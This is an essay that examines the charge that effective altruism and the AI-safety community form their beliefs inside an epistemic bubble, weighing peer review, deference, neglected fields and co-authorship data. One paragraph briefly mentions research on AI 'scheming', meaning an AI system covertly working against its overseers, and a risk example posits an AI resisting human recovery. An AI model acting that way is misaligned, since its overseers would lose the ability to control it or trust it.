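# Epistemic insularity: the charge that effective altruism reasons inside a bubble

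## What the charge says and where it came from

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do as much good as they can, and then act on what they find. This definition, which is close to the wording on the EA Forum's *Community epistemic health* page, leaves the choice of causes open. In practice, members put money and working time into fighting global poverty and disease, improving the welfare of farmed animals, and reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The movement has no official head. In early 2023, a large share of its money came through one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy.

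The AI-safety community consists of the researchers, funders and writers who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It overlaps with EA, but some people in AI safety have no tie to the movement, and many effective altruists never work on AI. The overlap is greatest among people who study existential risk, and most of the examples in this dispute come from that group.

The EA Forum is the movement's main discussion site. Anyone can post, and readers vote posts and comments up or down. The votes add up to a score called "karma", and a user's votes count for more as their own karma grows.

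Epistemic insularity is a community's habit of forming beliefs mainly from its own members' work, with little input or testing from outsiders. The best-known accusation that effective altruism (EA) is insular in this way is *Doing EA Better*, an essay of over 20,000 words. About ten effective altruists posted it on the EA Forum on 17 January 2023 under the name ConcernedEAs.

### Forerunners

Critics had made this complaint before. The EA Forum's *Criticism of effective altruism* page lists well over a hundred posts, and one of the oldest is Ben Kuhn's "A critique of effective altruism", from December 2013. In July 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer posted "Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists". In EA usage, value-alignment means sharing the movement's goals, though critics say it often means sharing a wider set of views. Cremer argued that the resulting sameness helps the movement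 in the short term but harms it later. "Democratising Risk", a 2021 paper by Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticised how the movement studies existential risk. Cremer announced it on the Forum that December under a title that ended "or how EA deals with critics".

ConcernedEAs drew heavily on this earlier work. They adopted Cremer and Kemp's term for EA's dominant way of thinking about existential risk, the "techno-utopian approach", and marked many of their proposed reforms as inspired by or stolen from Cremer's list.

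Kuhn's post has 5 comments on the Forum, Cremer's essay has 49, the "Democratising Risk" post has 311 and *Doing EA Better* has 384. The Forum grew over those ten years, so the rise can't show that more people came to agree with the charge, though it does show that the topic could start a very long argument by the end of 2021.

### How the post came about

Some of the ten had worried about the movement's direction since 2017. *Doing EA Better* grew out of conversations in the summer of 2022, when, by their account, they found that each had independently reached most of the same criticisms. The text started as about a dozen bullet points, and they had written most of it when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major EA donor and one of the movement's most visible spokespeople. They finished what they thought was the final draft in January,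 on the day a scandal broke over an old email by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher central to the study of existential risk.

John Halstead, an EA researcher who had written on climate change, replied beneath the post that people were mainly using the collapse to promote unrelated agendas that EA had so far rejected with good reason. ConcernedEAs answered that they had written most of the text before the crash and that the problems were older still. Readers cannot check the drafts, but the finished text fits that account fairly well, since far more of it is about reading lists, neglected disciplines and grantmaking methods than about Bankman-Fried.

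Most of the authors worked on existential risk, and many had trained in the humanities or social sciences. Most lived on precarious, grant-dependent work, or on savings while they applied for funding. A couple said they had left the movement disappointed or been pushed out for unorthodox views. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers, and on the ConcernedEAs account page they said they would probably remain so until the movement proved, at some sacrifice to itself, that "deep critique" was safe. They use that term for criticism of EA's basic assumptions, leaders or power structure, as opposed to technical corrections.

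### What it contains and how far it reaches

"Epistemics", one of the essay's three parts, starts from research on collective intelligence, which studies what makes groups good at solving problems. It argues that a group's composition and norms matter more than how well its members have trained themselves out of their biases, and that by this measure EA is too uniform, too hierarchical and too ready to defer. (To defer is to adopt a belief because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons oneself.) This part also criticises the movement's habit of quantifying everything, its dependence on a few funders and the Forum's weighted votes.

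In "Expertise & Rigour", the authors say that EA builds on informal blog posts that never went through peer review, in which independent specialists assess a work before publication and can demand changes or have it rejected. They also name whole disciplines that they think the movement has overlooked. "Governance & Power" covers who holds the money and who makes the decisions. The essay ends with a long list of suggested reforms.

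The essay says early on that its criticism is directed at certain "often influential" subparts of the movement. A footnote adds that most of the points apply to most of EA, but far more to its longtermist side, the people who give priority to the long-term future, than to work on global poverty or animals. If a charity evaluator in the poverty wing relies on trials run by outside economists, that does not rebut the main charge. It would also be unfair to quote the essay as a verdict on the whole movement.

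They also warn that not all ten agree with every point, and that some of what they describe rests on personal experience that they cannot cite, though they offer to supply details on request where anonymity allows. They think such cases are "probably not rare" because they have seen most of these things several times independently. That inference is weak, because ten people who found one another through shared misgivings are a poor sample of a movement of thousands, and their anecdotes can show that something happened but not how often.

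### Reception

*Doing EA Better* has 268 points on the EA Forum. A September 2022 essay on the dangers of maximisation by Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, has 533 points and 60 comments, so *Doing EA Better* drew about half the score but more than six times as many comments. The score is a weighted total of votes for and against, so 268 points does not mean 268 supporters. *Doing EA Better* also asked readers to vote on whether it was a useful contribution, not on whether they agreed with it.

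Halstead, in one of the fullest replies, disputed the research on diversity, defended value-alignment as a practical need for people who have to work together, and argued that EA is unusually open to criticism. ConcernedEAs had written that a community that wants to be collectively intelligent should be diverse along "essentially all dimensions", from cultural background and professional training to age. They now called that phrase an overstatement and sloppy writing, but maintained that the research includes findings in favour of some kinds of diversity, such as gender and age. Both sides accepted that the findings are mixed. The collective-intelligence argument at the start of the essay is therefore much less settled than its first wording suggested.

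Other responses focused on the proposed reforms. One day after the post appeared, Young (2023), in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, complained that the reforms sat in one long list at the bottom, and invited readers to vote on possible changes one at a time. ConcernedEAs then republished their essay in instalments, hoping readers would discuss the details. The instalments that appeared in the next two months attracted little interest, scoring between 3 and 22 points.

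### Three claims in one

The word "insular" covers several different accusations in the essay. Three of them concern how EA forms its beliefs:

1. EA treats in-group writing as established knowledge. A post by a well-known member enters reading lists and then decisions, although no outside specialist has tested it.
2. EA ignores outside disciplines and experts whose work bears directly on its problems.
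3. EA filters out dissenters. People who question basic assumptions or leading figures lose funding or a hearing, or they keep quiet because they expect to.

ConcernedEAs present these claims as parts of a loop in which insularity makes members overconfident, overconfident members dismiss specialists, the specialists give up and leave, and the remaining members meet even less disagreement. That may be right, but each claim can be true or false without the others. A movement might rely on its own posts because no academic field had yet studied the question. It might overlook disaster research out of ignorance and still welcome a disaster researcher who turned up. Or it might read widely and still punish any employee who embarrassed a funder. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and the remedies differ.

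### Bubble or echo chamber

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, defines an epistemic bubble as a social structure with "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission". Relevant voices are missing, whether or not anyone meant to leave them out. Nguyen gives the example of a person whose whole social network consists of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person will hear all about new opera and ballet, but may miss both developments in rap and the country's slide into fascism. Such gaps can exist even when everyone in the network is intelligent and honest.

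A bubble also inflates confidence, because people inside it often meet agreement, and agreement is normally a reason to be surer of a belief. Nguyen describes two ways this goes wrong. Followers who merely repeat what their guru says add nothing to the guru's own word, just as a second copy of a newspaper adds nothing to the first. And someone who picks advisers because they believe in the Paleo diet learns very little from their unanimous support for it, even if each adviser reached that belief independently. If EA organisations hire and fund people for sharing a package of views, those people's agreement is likewise only weak evidence for the views. Agreement among the members of ConcernedEAs is also weak evidence for their shared criticisms, because those criticisms brought them together.

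Second-hand agreement can still carry weight, though. Most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data themselves, but Nguyen grants that their agreement counts because they have good reasons for trusting the specialists they rely on. How much weight agreement within EA carries likewise depends on whether members defer to posts and people that have earned their trust.

Nguyen uses the term "echo chamber" for a community that creates a large gap in trust between members and non-members by discrediting outsiders and boosting the standing of insiders. Membership requires agreement with a set of core beliefs, some of which support that gap. The model case is the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, as the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella described it. Limbaugh's listeners could hear the mainstream press but had learned in advance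 not to believe it. In the most resistant cases, the leader predicts that outsiders will attack the group, so each attack confirms what the leader said.

Exposure to the missing voices can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it does nothing or makes matters worse. Nguyen thinks that escaping an echo chamber depends on repairing trust. The paper's main example is Derek Black, whose father raised him as a white nationalist, and who began to change after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners. This is a single case, and it is very different from a dispute about reading lists.

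The claims about in-group writing and neglected disciplines describe a bubble. If they are right, reading papers from outside and talking with the people who wrote them should fix much of the problem. The claim about dissenters describes an echo chamber, at least where members dismiss critics as "non-value-aligned" or as having "poor epistemics", because these labels count against critics before anyone has weighed their arguments. The term fits less well where critics stay silent for fear of losing a grant. That is closer to censorship, which Nguyen lists among the causes of bubbles. A community can be both a bubble and an echo chamber to varying degrees. ConcernedEAs blame EA's structures, credit its leaders with good intentions, and do not allege the deliberate manipulation that Nguyen suspects is behind most echo chambers.

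Nguyen's distinction also affects what counts as evidence. Some media researchers concluded that echo chambers hardly exist, because liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites. Nguyen objects that this is evidence only against bubbles, since people can read a source and still distrust it. Similarly, the Forum's long catalogue of criticism shows that effective altruists can easily find objections to their movement, but it doesn't show whether they give those objections a fair hearing.

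Philosophers have since questioned parts of this scheme. Sheeks (2022), in *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble*, asks whether we can assume that bubbles and echo chambers are bad for knowledge. Nguyen defines a bubble as having inadequate coverage, so it is flawed by definition. But Nguyen also says that leaving out sources is not a fault in itself, because there are too many to cover and many are terrible. A critic of EA therefore has to show that the missing field was relevant, not just that EA left it out.

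The other doubt is whether contact with outsiders would solve the problem. Pollock argues in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance* that people in a bubble can find it hard to learn from outsiders even when they meet them, because the two sides are less likely to share habits of speech and interpretation. EA has a large vocabulary of its own, and some of its terms look like ordinary ones. For instance, it uses "risk" for much of what a disaster researcher would call a "hazard", while the researcher would keep "risk" for the potential for harm. Effective altruists and outside researchers may therefore need more than meetings or shared reading to learn much from each other.

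## How forum posts come to count as established knowledge

The alleged process starts when a well-known effective altruist spends a few days or weeks on a question and posts a tentative answer. Other posts link to it. Someone putting together a reading list includes it because it is short, clear and free. New members then learn the answer in a fellowship (in EA, usually a discussion course of several weeks), and some of them later rely on it when they award grants or advise on policy. At each step the claim looks better supported, even if everyone involved is honest and nobody has checked the post.

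In *Doing EA Better*, ConcernedEAs say that quick posts by prominent members with little relevant training enter a "canon" of highly cited works. People fill bibliographies and fellowship courses from this canon, and members then treat the topic as more or less dealt with. The people who write these posts often don't want this to happen, so the complaint is mainly about readers and course organisers. ConcernedEAs like the Forum's low barrier to entry and think EA is much better than academia in this respect. They object when the work stops at the post and no specialist from outside the movement ever tests it.

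According to ConcernedEAs, a few writers dominate the reading lists, above all Bostrom and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Most lists on existential risk include almost no academic papers except those by senior members of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Student groups get money to give away EA-friendly books in bulk, and members generally regard reading other books as a poor use of time. A newcomer can easily conclude that nobody outside EA has written much of value on the subject.

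ConcernedEAs give two examples of the last step, from reading list to decision. The ITN framework ranks causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. ConcernedEAs say that EA uses both to make highly consequential funding and policy decisions, although neither has had much rigorous peer review. John Halstead replied that Bostrom's papers on differential technological development had passed peer review. His reply weakens that example, but peer review of the founding papers is less than the sustained academic debate ConcernedEAs wanted, and the reply does not apply to the ITN framework.

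Michael Cohen, who worked on AI safety as a doctoral student at the same Oxford institute, describes a similar process in that field. Researchers read a blog post that builds an intuition for some claim and decide that the claim is worth looking into. After hearing many colleagues say the same, they start to think it is probably plausible. By the time people begin projects that assume it, it is a mainstream view. Cohen's example concerns systems that learn by imitating humans. Peer-reviewed work had argued that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners, which learn by pursuing reward, would very likely kill everyone under certain conditions. Cohen knew of no reviewed paper or academic book that made the same case for imitators. He thought the claim was probably false and complained that the field had never demanded a rigorous argument for it. As Cohen admits, true claims could also spread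 this way, so his account doesn't show that the claims that do are wrong.

### Reviewers, citations and authors

The philosopher David Thorstad asks who reviews EA's work, what it cites and who writes it. Much EA work has no reviewers. When an EA organisation commissions reviews, the reviewers often have no doctorate and few publications, and share the movement's outlook. They also often lack a journal reviewer's power to block or alter the text.

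Thorstad also thinks that non-scholarly publications cite far less than scholarly ones and often cite other non-scholarly publications. If similarly motivated authors keep citing one another, readers may see a consensus that isn't there. Too much trust in leading figures makes this worse, because their opinions start to serve as citations. Many of the authors, including some who wrote canonical texts, are young and have neither a doctorate in the field nor much of a publication record. Thorstad asks whether effective altruists should defer less to them and more to scholars who already work on the same questions.

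The point about authors matters more to readers who can't check the argument, including many people on an introductory course, than to readers who can judge it without relying on who wrote it. Thorstad presented all of this as a preview of topics for a blog series, without a full defence, and noted that the blog was itself largely unvetted.

Nobody seems to have published a count of what EA posts, reports and reading lists cite, though a count for the main fellowship courses would be fairly easy. For now, the claim about citations rests on the impressions of people who have read a lot of EA writing. Those impressions may well be accurate, but we can't tell from them whether 40% or 90% of the citations are to EA sources.

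### When five reports are worth one

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. The reader then finds five reports supporting it, each three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, each report multiplies the odds by three if the reports are independent. Five such reports raise the odds to 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of about 96%.

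But if all five reports repeat a single source, the reader can multiply by three only once, which gives odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. If the five reports drew on two independent sources, the probability would be 50%. With three it would be 75%, and with four 90%.

Many real cases fall in between, because people who repeat a claim have often given it some thought. Suppose four later authors each check the original report separately, and each would endorse the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds by 1.5. Together with the original report, the four endorsements bring the probability to about 63%, well above 25% and well below 96%. If a fifth person checks the report and rejects it, that divides the odds by four, and the probability falls to about 30%. But the reader may never learn of the rejection, because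 someone who finds a post unconvincing may just close the tab.

To tell these cases apart, a reader would need to know whether the later authors had their own evidence or only a link to the first post, whether they would have spoken up if they had disagreed, and how many other people looked into the claim and dropped it. Links and footnotes help with the first question. The other two are very hard to answer from outside, and a post's score on the Forum doesn't help with either.

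Published research can have this problem too. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), quotes a team of researchers on the study of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly works against the people in charge of it. They warn that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers reporting such behaviour, and that these authors belong to a tight-knit community that already expected very powerful AI soon. Each experiment produces new data, so ten such papers are stronger evidence than ten posts repeating one another, but probably weaker evidence than ten papers from unconnected teams.

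### When inside knowledge helps

People who have followed EA for years may know how one of its beliefs arose. In *Ingroup deference* (2023), Philip Trammell, who writes on the economics of philanthropy, works out when that knowledge should move them towards the movement's view. Trammell had long held that, to a first approximation, effective altruists should defer to one another no more than to anybody else, because groups that favour their own judgment end up in echo chambers. Trammell now thinks this goes too far. If EA's view started out ordinary and changed because members did research, people who know this have reason to move towards it. If the view was unusual from the beginning, they should move away from it, towards what people outside EA believe.

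Trammell illustrates this with a population in which half are sceptics, who initially give a claim a probability of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. One person, A, does some research. There is a 1 in 10 chance that it justifies raising the probability by 1/6, a 1 in 10 chance that it justifies lowering it by 1/6, and otherwise A learns nothing. A then reports a probability of 1/2.

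Most people can't tell whether A is an enthusiast who learned nothing or a sceptic who found something. Because the enthusiast is eight times as likely, they should raise their own probability by only a ninth of 1/6, or about two percentage points. Someone who knows that A started as a sceptic can add the full 1/6, going from 1/3 to 1/2 or from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who knows that A was an enthusiast all along shouldn't change their probability.

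Trammell also warns against dismissing outsiders for not having studied the arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has thought about AI catastrophe for much longer than Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, but Trammell counts Zuckerberg's continued disbelief despite Yudkowsky's testimony as evidence too. Trammell makes the same point about Sikh scholars, who presumably know the arguments about Sikhism best but should still learn something from the many people who found it too implausible to look into.

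The rule is hard to apply because it depends on an honest history of each belief, which insiders would have to supply. Trammell is confident, for instance, that effective altruists give a low probability to existential catastrophe from climate change because they have thought harder about existential risk. ConcernedEAs think that on this topic the movement listens only to experts whose views suit it. When a commenter raised worries about applying the rule, Trammell accepted that an idea this hard to put into practice might offer few practical lessons.

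### Cohen's case for peer review

Cohen would rather rely on peer review than on each reader's knowledge of the movement's history. If a large group of people has tried about as hard as you have to answer a question, Cohen argues, their consensus is more likely to be right than you are. Many communities have looked for the best way to establish truths together, and peer review has spread through what Cohen believes is every academic discipline. Governments also base their decisions on it whenever they can. Cohen concludes that a small movement should assume its own substitute is worse, even if nobody can say exactly why. Cohen defines peer review broadly, to include cases where everyone with the expertise to follow a piece of work comes to accept it, as physicists did with general relativity.

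Upvotes and comments do not meet this standard, whether on the EA Forum, on LessWrong (the rationalist community's site, where much AI-safety work appears) or on LessWrong's more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Cohen suggests that authors take commenters' concerns less seriously because commenters are not experts and can't stop publication. A post also stays up when its author and a critic are still arguing deep in the comments, where few people read the exchange.

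Cohen still wants researchers to explore any unreviewed claim that would be a big deal if true and try to turn it into a paper, and thinks funders can pay for that. But Cohen thinks decision-makers should act only on peer-reviewed work, or on a consensus of experienced academics who take review seriously.

An obvious objection is that the study of AI risk would never have started if everyone had followed this advice. Cohen answers that investigating a claim is different from accepting it. Suppose a president had come across LessWrong before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and had declined to base policy on such immature research. Cohen thinks that would have been a mistake, but that the principle behind it usually serves presidents well, and that researchers could have carried on regardless. When others object that many true claims exist only in unreviewed posts, Cohen asks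 how many false claims in the same posts are equally well respected.

Others complain that reviewers lack the background to judge work on AI risk. Cohen points out that a paper containing his full argument that advanced AI would, under certain conditions, probably cause extinction passed peer review at a venue backed by AAAI, a major AI association. This shows that such a paper can get through, but a single acceptance is weak evidence of how often reviewers misjudge such work.

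The objection that peer review is slow is harder to answer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI-safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Cohen replies that somebody has to bear the burden of careful checking, much as somebody has to pay for developing a drug, so the inconvenience doesn't show that a less burdensome system exists.

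That works only if the delay leads to careful checking. Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand their reviews to ChatGPT, and that the organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, have condemned the practice. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds also now post preprints before review. This weakens an argument from convention, because the convention has changed in the discipline closest to AI safety. Still, a preprint on its way to a conference differs from a post that no outside specialist will ever assess.

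Some reasons for avoiding peer review have little to do with its quality. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI-safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual venues. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. The first reason comes close to a description of an epistemic bubble by people inside it.

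Cohen's best example was a theorem of his own, published at a top conference on AI theory. He summarised it as showing that a certain agent, with one parameter set high enough, will reach at least human-level intelligence without aiming to kill everyone. The matching post on the Alignment Forum drew 22 upvotes and one comment, and Cohen took this as a sign of the community's poor judgment.

A commenter who liked Cohen's work, and had put another of his papers on a syllabus, disagreed. The theorem applies only to an agent that can be built, has initial beliefs that include the truth, and learns from a human mentor. The commenter called it a standard academic failing to adopt assumptions that make a problem solvable but the answer much less relevant. Another reply defended the paper for at least stating its assumptions, which most work does not. Cohen answered that the set of initial beliefs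 could be as large as one liked, so long as it contained the truth, and that the theorem assumed nothing about the mentor. The original commenter maintained that the system would be only as safe as its mentor. Cohen granted that some design choices made the agent intractable. The theorem had already passed peer review, and the comments added a useful argument about whether it mattered.

### What researchers have measured

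Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that overlapping groups interested in EA, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In their view, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They open with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and spends evenings reading papers on the community's forums. People like this can carry a claim into companies, universities and policy organisations without any new evidence for it.

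The study describes how such a system works, but doesn't show how often poorly supported claims get through. The study's own review was also unusual. The editors of the special issue it appeared in told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to get published, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors blamed this struggle on computing venues discouraging criticism of their own community, and they may be right. But Thorstad's worry about reviewers who share the author's outlook also applies here.

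The lawyer Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, rejects the label "insular" because the community has members from many countries and professions, including computer scientists and law professors. That is a fair point about membership, but it doesn't settle much about whether the community's knowledge is insular, since a lawyer and a programmer can both have learned the subject from the same dozen posts.

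The best source for numbers is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased systems. They used the keywords to label each paper and each author as safety, ethics or mixed, and mapped which authors had written papers together. The map includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

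They found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. The share is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. If researchers paired up at random, about half of collaborations would stay within one field. Just 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the fields.

The overall figure is higher than either camp's because a collaboration across the divide lowers both camps' shares but counts only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, stay within a camp. This calculation gives the overall figure without a separate category for collaborations with mixed authors, who make up 51% of the people on the map. The overall figure therefore seems to describe researchers who stick to one field, and the whole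 network is probably less divided than it suggests.

The study is indirect evidence about EA. Co-authorship shows who works together, not who reads or cites whom, and the data don't identify which researchers are effective altruists. The separation also exists on both sides, so it doesn't show that AI safety in particular is closed. Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings, so their sample excludes the forum posts at the centre of the complaint.

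The sample includes 2,874 papers purely on safety, so much safety work now passes peer review. That fits poorly with Cohen's picture of a community that has largely abandoned peer review. But Cohen was most worried about the community's core beliefs, and a keyword count can't show whether these papers defend those beliefs or deal with narrower technical problems. Roytburg and Miller want more venues that safety and ethics researchers share, and they addressed their paper to the community around the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which already tries to bring the two groups together.

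### Proposed norms for safety research

A conference reviewer reads a paper but rarely repeats the work. In July 2026, Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, argued in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI safety needs a stricter standard. Navaie starts from the difference between showing that a system can do something and showing that it will not do something, even under pressure. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most purposes, but in safety research the remaining 0.1% may include a catastrophic failure.

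Navaie scored ten alignment papers as a pilot. Nine substantively discussed remaining risks or limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie calculates that, with a sample this small, the true rate of such citations could still be as high as 27.8%. The result is also less damning because a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself. Navaie was the only scorer, and the pilot has no comparison group of ordinary AI papers. A larger study, with at least thirty papers and a second scorer, is under way.

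One of the eight principles in the proposed code is independent verification. This is also the remedy for false consensus, because a second report deserves full weight only if its authors did their own checking. Conferences, funders and laboratories would score research against the code, and four levels of disclosure would cover findings that are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full. The code is meant to let outsiders inspect and contest researchers' claims, and Navaie doesn't claim that it can certify any AI system as safe. Navaie treats adoption as a coordination problem, because the first to follow the code would be at a disadvantage against everyone who didn't.

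## Whether outside disciplines and experts are passed over

In *Doing EA Better*, ConcernedEAs say that effective altruists often don't know which outside specialists to ask to test their claims. They name disaster risk reduction, futures studies, and science and technology studies as fields that bear directly on existential risk and that the movement has almost entirely ignored. They think the movement never engaged with this work, rather than rejecting it for good reasons. In their view, it built the study of existential risk almost from scratch with methods its members already liked.

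### Hazard and vulnerability

Disaster risk reduction is the study and practice of limiting the harm from events such as floods and earthquakes. Its researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a possible cause of harm, such as a river in flood. Exposure is the people and things in its way, such as a town on the flood plain. Vulnerability is what makes the town easy to harm, such as weak walls or the lack of a warning system. ConcernedEAs say that any course on disaster risk begins with these distinctions, and that the field stopped focusing on hazards decades ago and now puts far more weight on vulnerability.

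The most common approach in EA starts from a list of hazards, chiefly AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear war and climate change. Researchers estimate how likely each is to cause an existential catastrophe, then mostly work on each one separately. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp consider this approach too flawed and risky for the field to rely on. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million by December 2021 for work on potential risks from AI (not all of it about existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks.

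An invented example shows why the choice of approach could matter. Suppose ten hazards each have a 1% chance of striking this century, and civilisation has a 20% chance of collapsing if one does. The total risk of collapse is about 2%. Halving the chance of one hazard lowers the total to 1.9%. Halving civilisation's vulnerability, so that a hazard that strikes causes collapse only 10% of the time, lowers it to 1%, which is ten times the reduction. Measures that reduce vulnerability may also help against hazards that nobody has thought of.

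Someone who prefers to work on particular hazards can answer with different numbers. Suppose one hazard has a 10% chance of striking and the other nine have 0.1% each, again with a 20% chance of collapse after a strike. The total chance of collapse is now 2.18%. Suppose also that resilience measures, such as food stores and backup power, help against the nine small hazards but not the large one, perhaps because the large one is an AI system that works against people's attempts to recover. Halving the chance of the large hazard cuts the total to 1.18%, while halving vulnerability to the other nine cuts it only to 2.09%. To reach 1.18%, resilience measures would also have to lower the chance of collapse after the large hazard from 20% to about 11%.

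Which side is right therefore depends on whether different hazards share a vulnerability and whether one hazard is much bigger than the rest. ConcernedEAs put the burden of proof on the hazard-first side. Most people who work on risk turn to resilience when they are very uncertain, and existential risk is about as uncertain as any. That seems a fair starting point, but disaster researchers learned much of what they know from earthquakes and storms, which nobody can prevent. People make AI systems and engineered pathogens, and could make them more safely or not at all. Prevention may therefore deserve a bigger share of the effort in existential risk than in earthquake planning.

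ConcernedEAs report that when a young effective altruist with a background in disaster risk reduction expressed an interest in existential risk, other members repeatedly told them to leave the field and work on AI alignment. This was reasonable career advice if the second set of numbers is right, but if the first is right, the movement was turning away knowledge it badly needed. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone would have to estimate how far the same measures help against each hazard, and a disaster researcher would be well placed to help with this.

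### Scenarios instead of probabilities

Futures studies is the study of what may happen over the long term. According to ConcernedEAs, its scholars recognised in the 1960s and 1970s that numerical forecasts work badly for distant, complex or very rare events. They now combine forecasts with other methods or do without them. In scenario planning, for example, a group describes several different futures and checks how a plan would fare in each, often without estimating how likely any of them is. One advantage is that the exercise can reveal possibilities that a forecast would have missed because nobody had thought of them.

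A related school, decision-making under deep uncertainty, looks for plans that do tolerably well across many futures. Suppose plan A is worth 100 if a forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong, while plan B is worth 60 either way. Someone who is confident that the forecast has a 70% chance of being right picks A, which has an expected value of 70. Someone who thinks the chance could be anywhere between 30% and 90% may well prefer B. ConcernedEAs cite water planning in the Colorado River Basin and the Dutch "Room for the River" programme as cases where governments have used this approach.

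Even with these methods, a funder with money for two projects out of ten still has to decide which futures matter more. A stated probability at least lets other people argue with that decision. Using scenarios alongside forecasts is therefore much easier to defend than replacing forecasts with them.

Nathaniel Cooke made the first of these cases to effective altruists and forecasters in April 2024, in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk Frameworks Beyond Forecasting*. The post explains the disaster-research model, adding people's capacity to cope and their response, and recommends qualitative methods to complement forecasting. Cooke admits that the model may not apply perfectly to global catastrophes. Nuño Sempere, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, edited the post, and it has 83 points on the EA Forum, so at least some forecasters and Forum readers were interested in these fields. But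 Cooke wrote it because these communities still thought about risk along "rather idiosyncratic and limited lines" more than a year after *Doing EA Better*.

### Which climate experts?

ConcernedEAs also accuse the movement of picking its experts by their conclusions. When Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, warns that AI could threaten humanity, effective altruists point to his standing in the field. When Tim Lenton or Johan Rockström, who have comparable standing in Earth-system science, say the same about climate change, effective altruists ignore or attack them. Effective altruists also quote moderate statements by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to argue that climate change is not an existential risk. ConcernedEAs doubt that a similar panel on AI would say anything nearly as extreme as the views of prominent effective altruists. Not all of them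 agree with Lenton or Rockström, but they object to the double standard.

John Halstead replied that his view matches "all climate economics" and that he knew of no point where he disagreed with the IPCC. He said that only some activists and a few scientists think 4°C of warming would kill everyone. His book-length report, *Climate change and longtermism*, says that the costs of climate change will fall disproportionately on poorer people, but that average living standards still rise in almost all climate-economy models and income per person looks set to grow by several hundred percent by the end of the century. Halstead asked why the movement should ignore climate economists, the one group that tries to add up the total costs, and listen to Lenton and Rockström instead.

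That is a good answer to the claim that he ignores experts, but it leaves open which experts to follow, and the economists are not an obvious choice either. The climate economist Gernot Wagner (2021), in *Why climate economics may be downplaying the threat*, said that the costs of a warmer world are steep and even harder to add up. Projections of average income are also a poor guide to how likely things are to go far worse than the models project, which is what matters most for existential risk. ConcernedEAs worry about chains of events in which warming damages food supplies, shortages lead to conflict, and societies fail. Earth-system scientists know a good deal about how warming could damage food supplies, and economists know about some of the costs, but neither group specializes in how societies collapse.

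Halstead's reply also addresses only half of the complaint. If effective altruists should follow most specialists on climate, they need a reason to follow Russell rather than the typical AI researcher on AI. The reason may be that a minority can have better arguments. But then effective altruists should also consider Lenton and Rockström's arguments, however few of their colleagues agree.

### When to disagree with the experts

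Most experts will be outside any small community. A computational physicist who has written critically about EA estimates, counting generously, that about 20,000 people belong to EA or the closely related rationalist community, or one in 60,000 people in the developed world. Even if their average IQ were 128, as one estimate has it, they would be only about one in 10,000 of the people who score above 130. In the United States, the two communities include perhaps 170 of 1.3 million lawyers and 5,650 of 4.4 million software engineers.

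The physicist concludes that when such a community disagrees with outside specialists, it should start by assuming that it is wrong. It needs a good explanation of how it came to know better, and agreement inside the group isn't one, just as agreement on a forum for religious physicists wouldn't show what physicists in general believe about God. The physicist advises searching the literature first and emailing an expert before starting a project, because an hour or two of conversation can save months of work.

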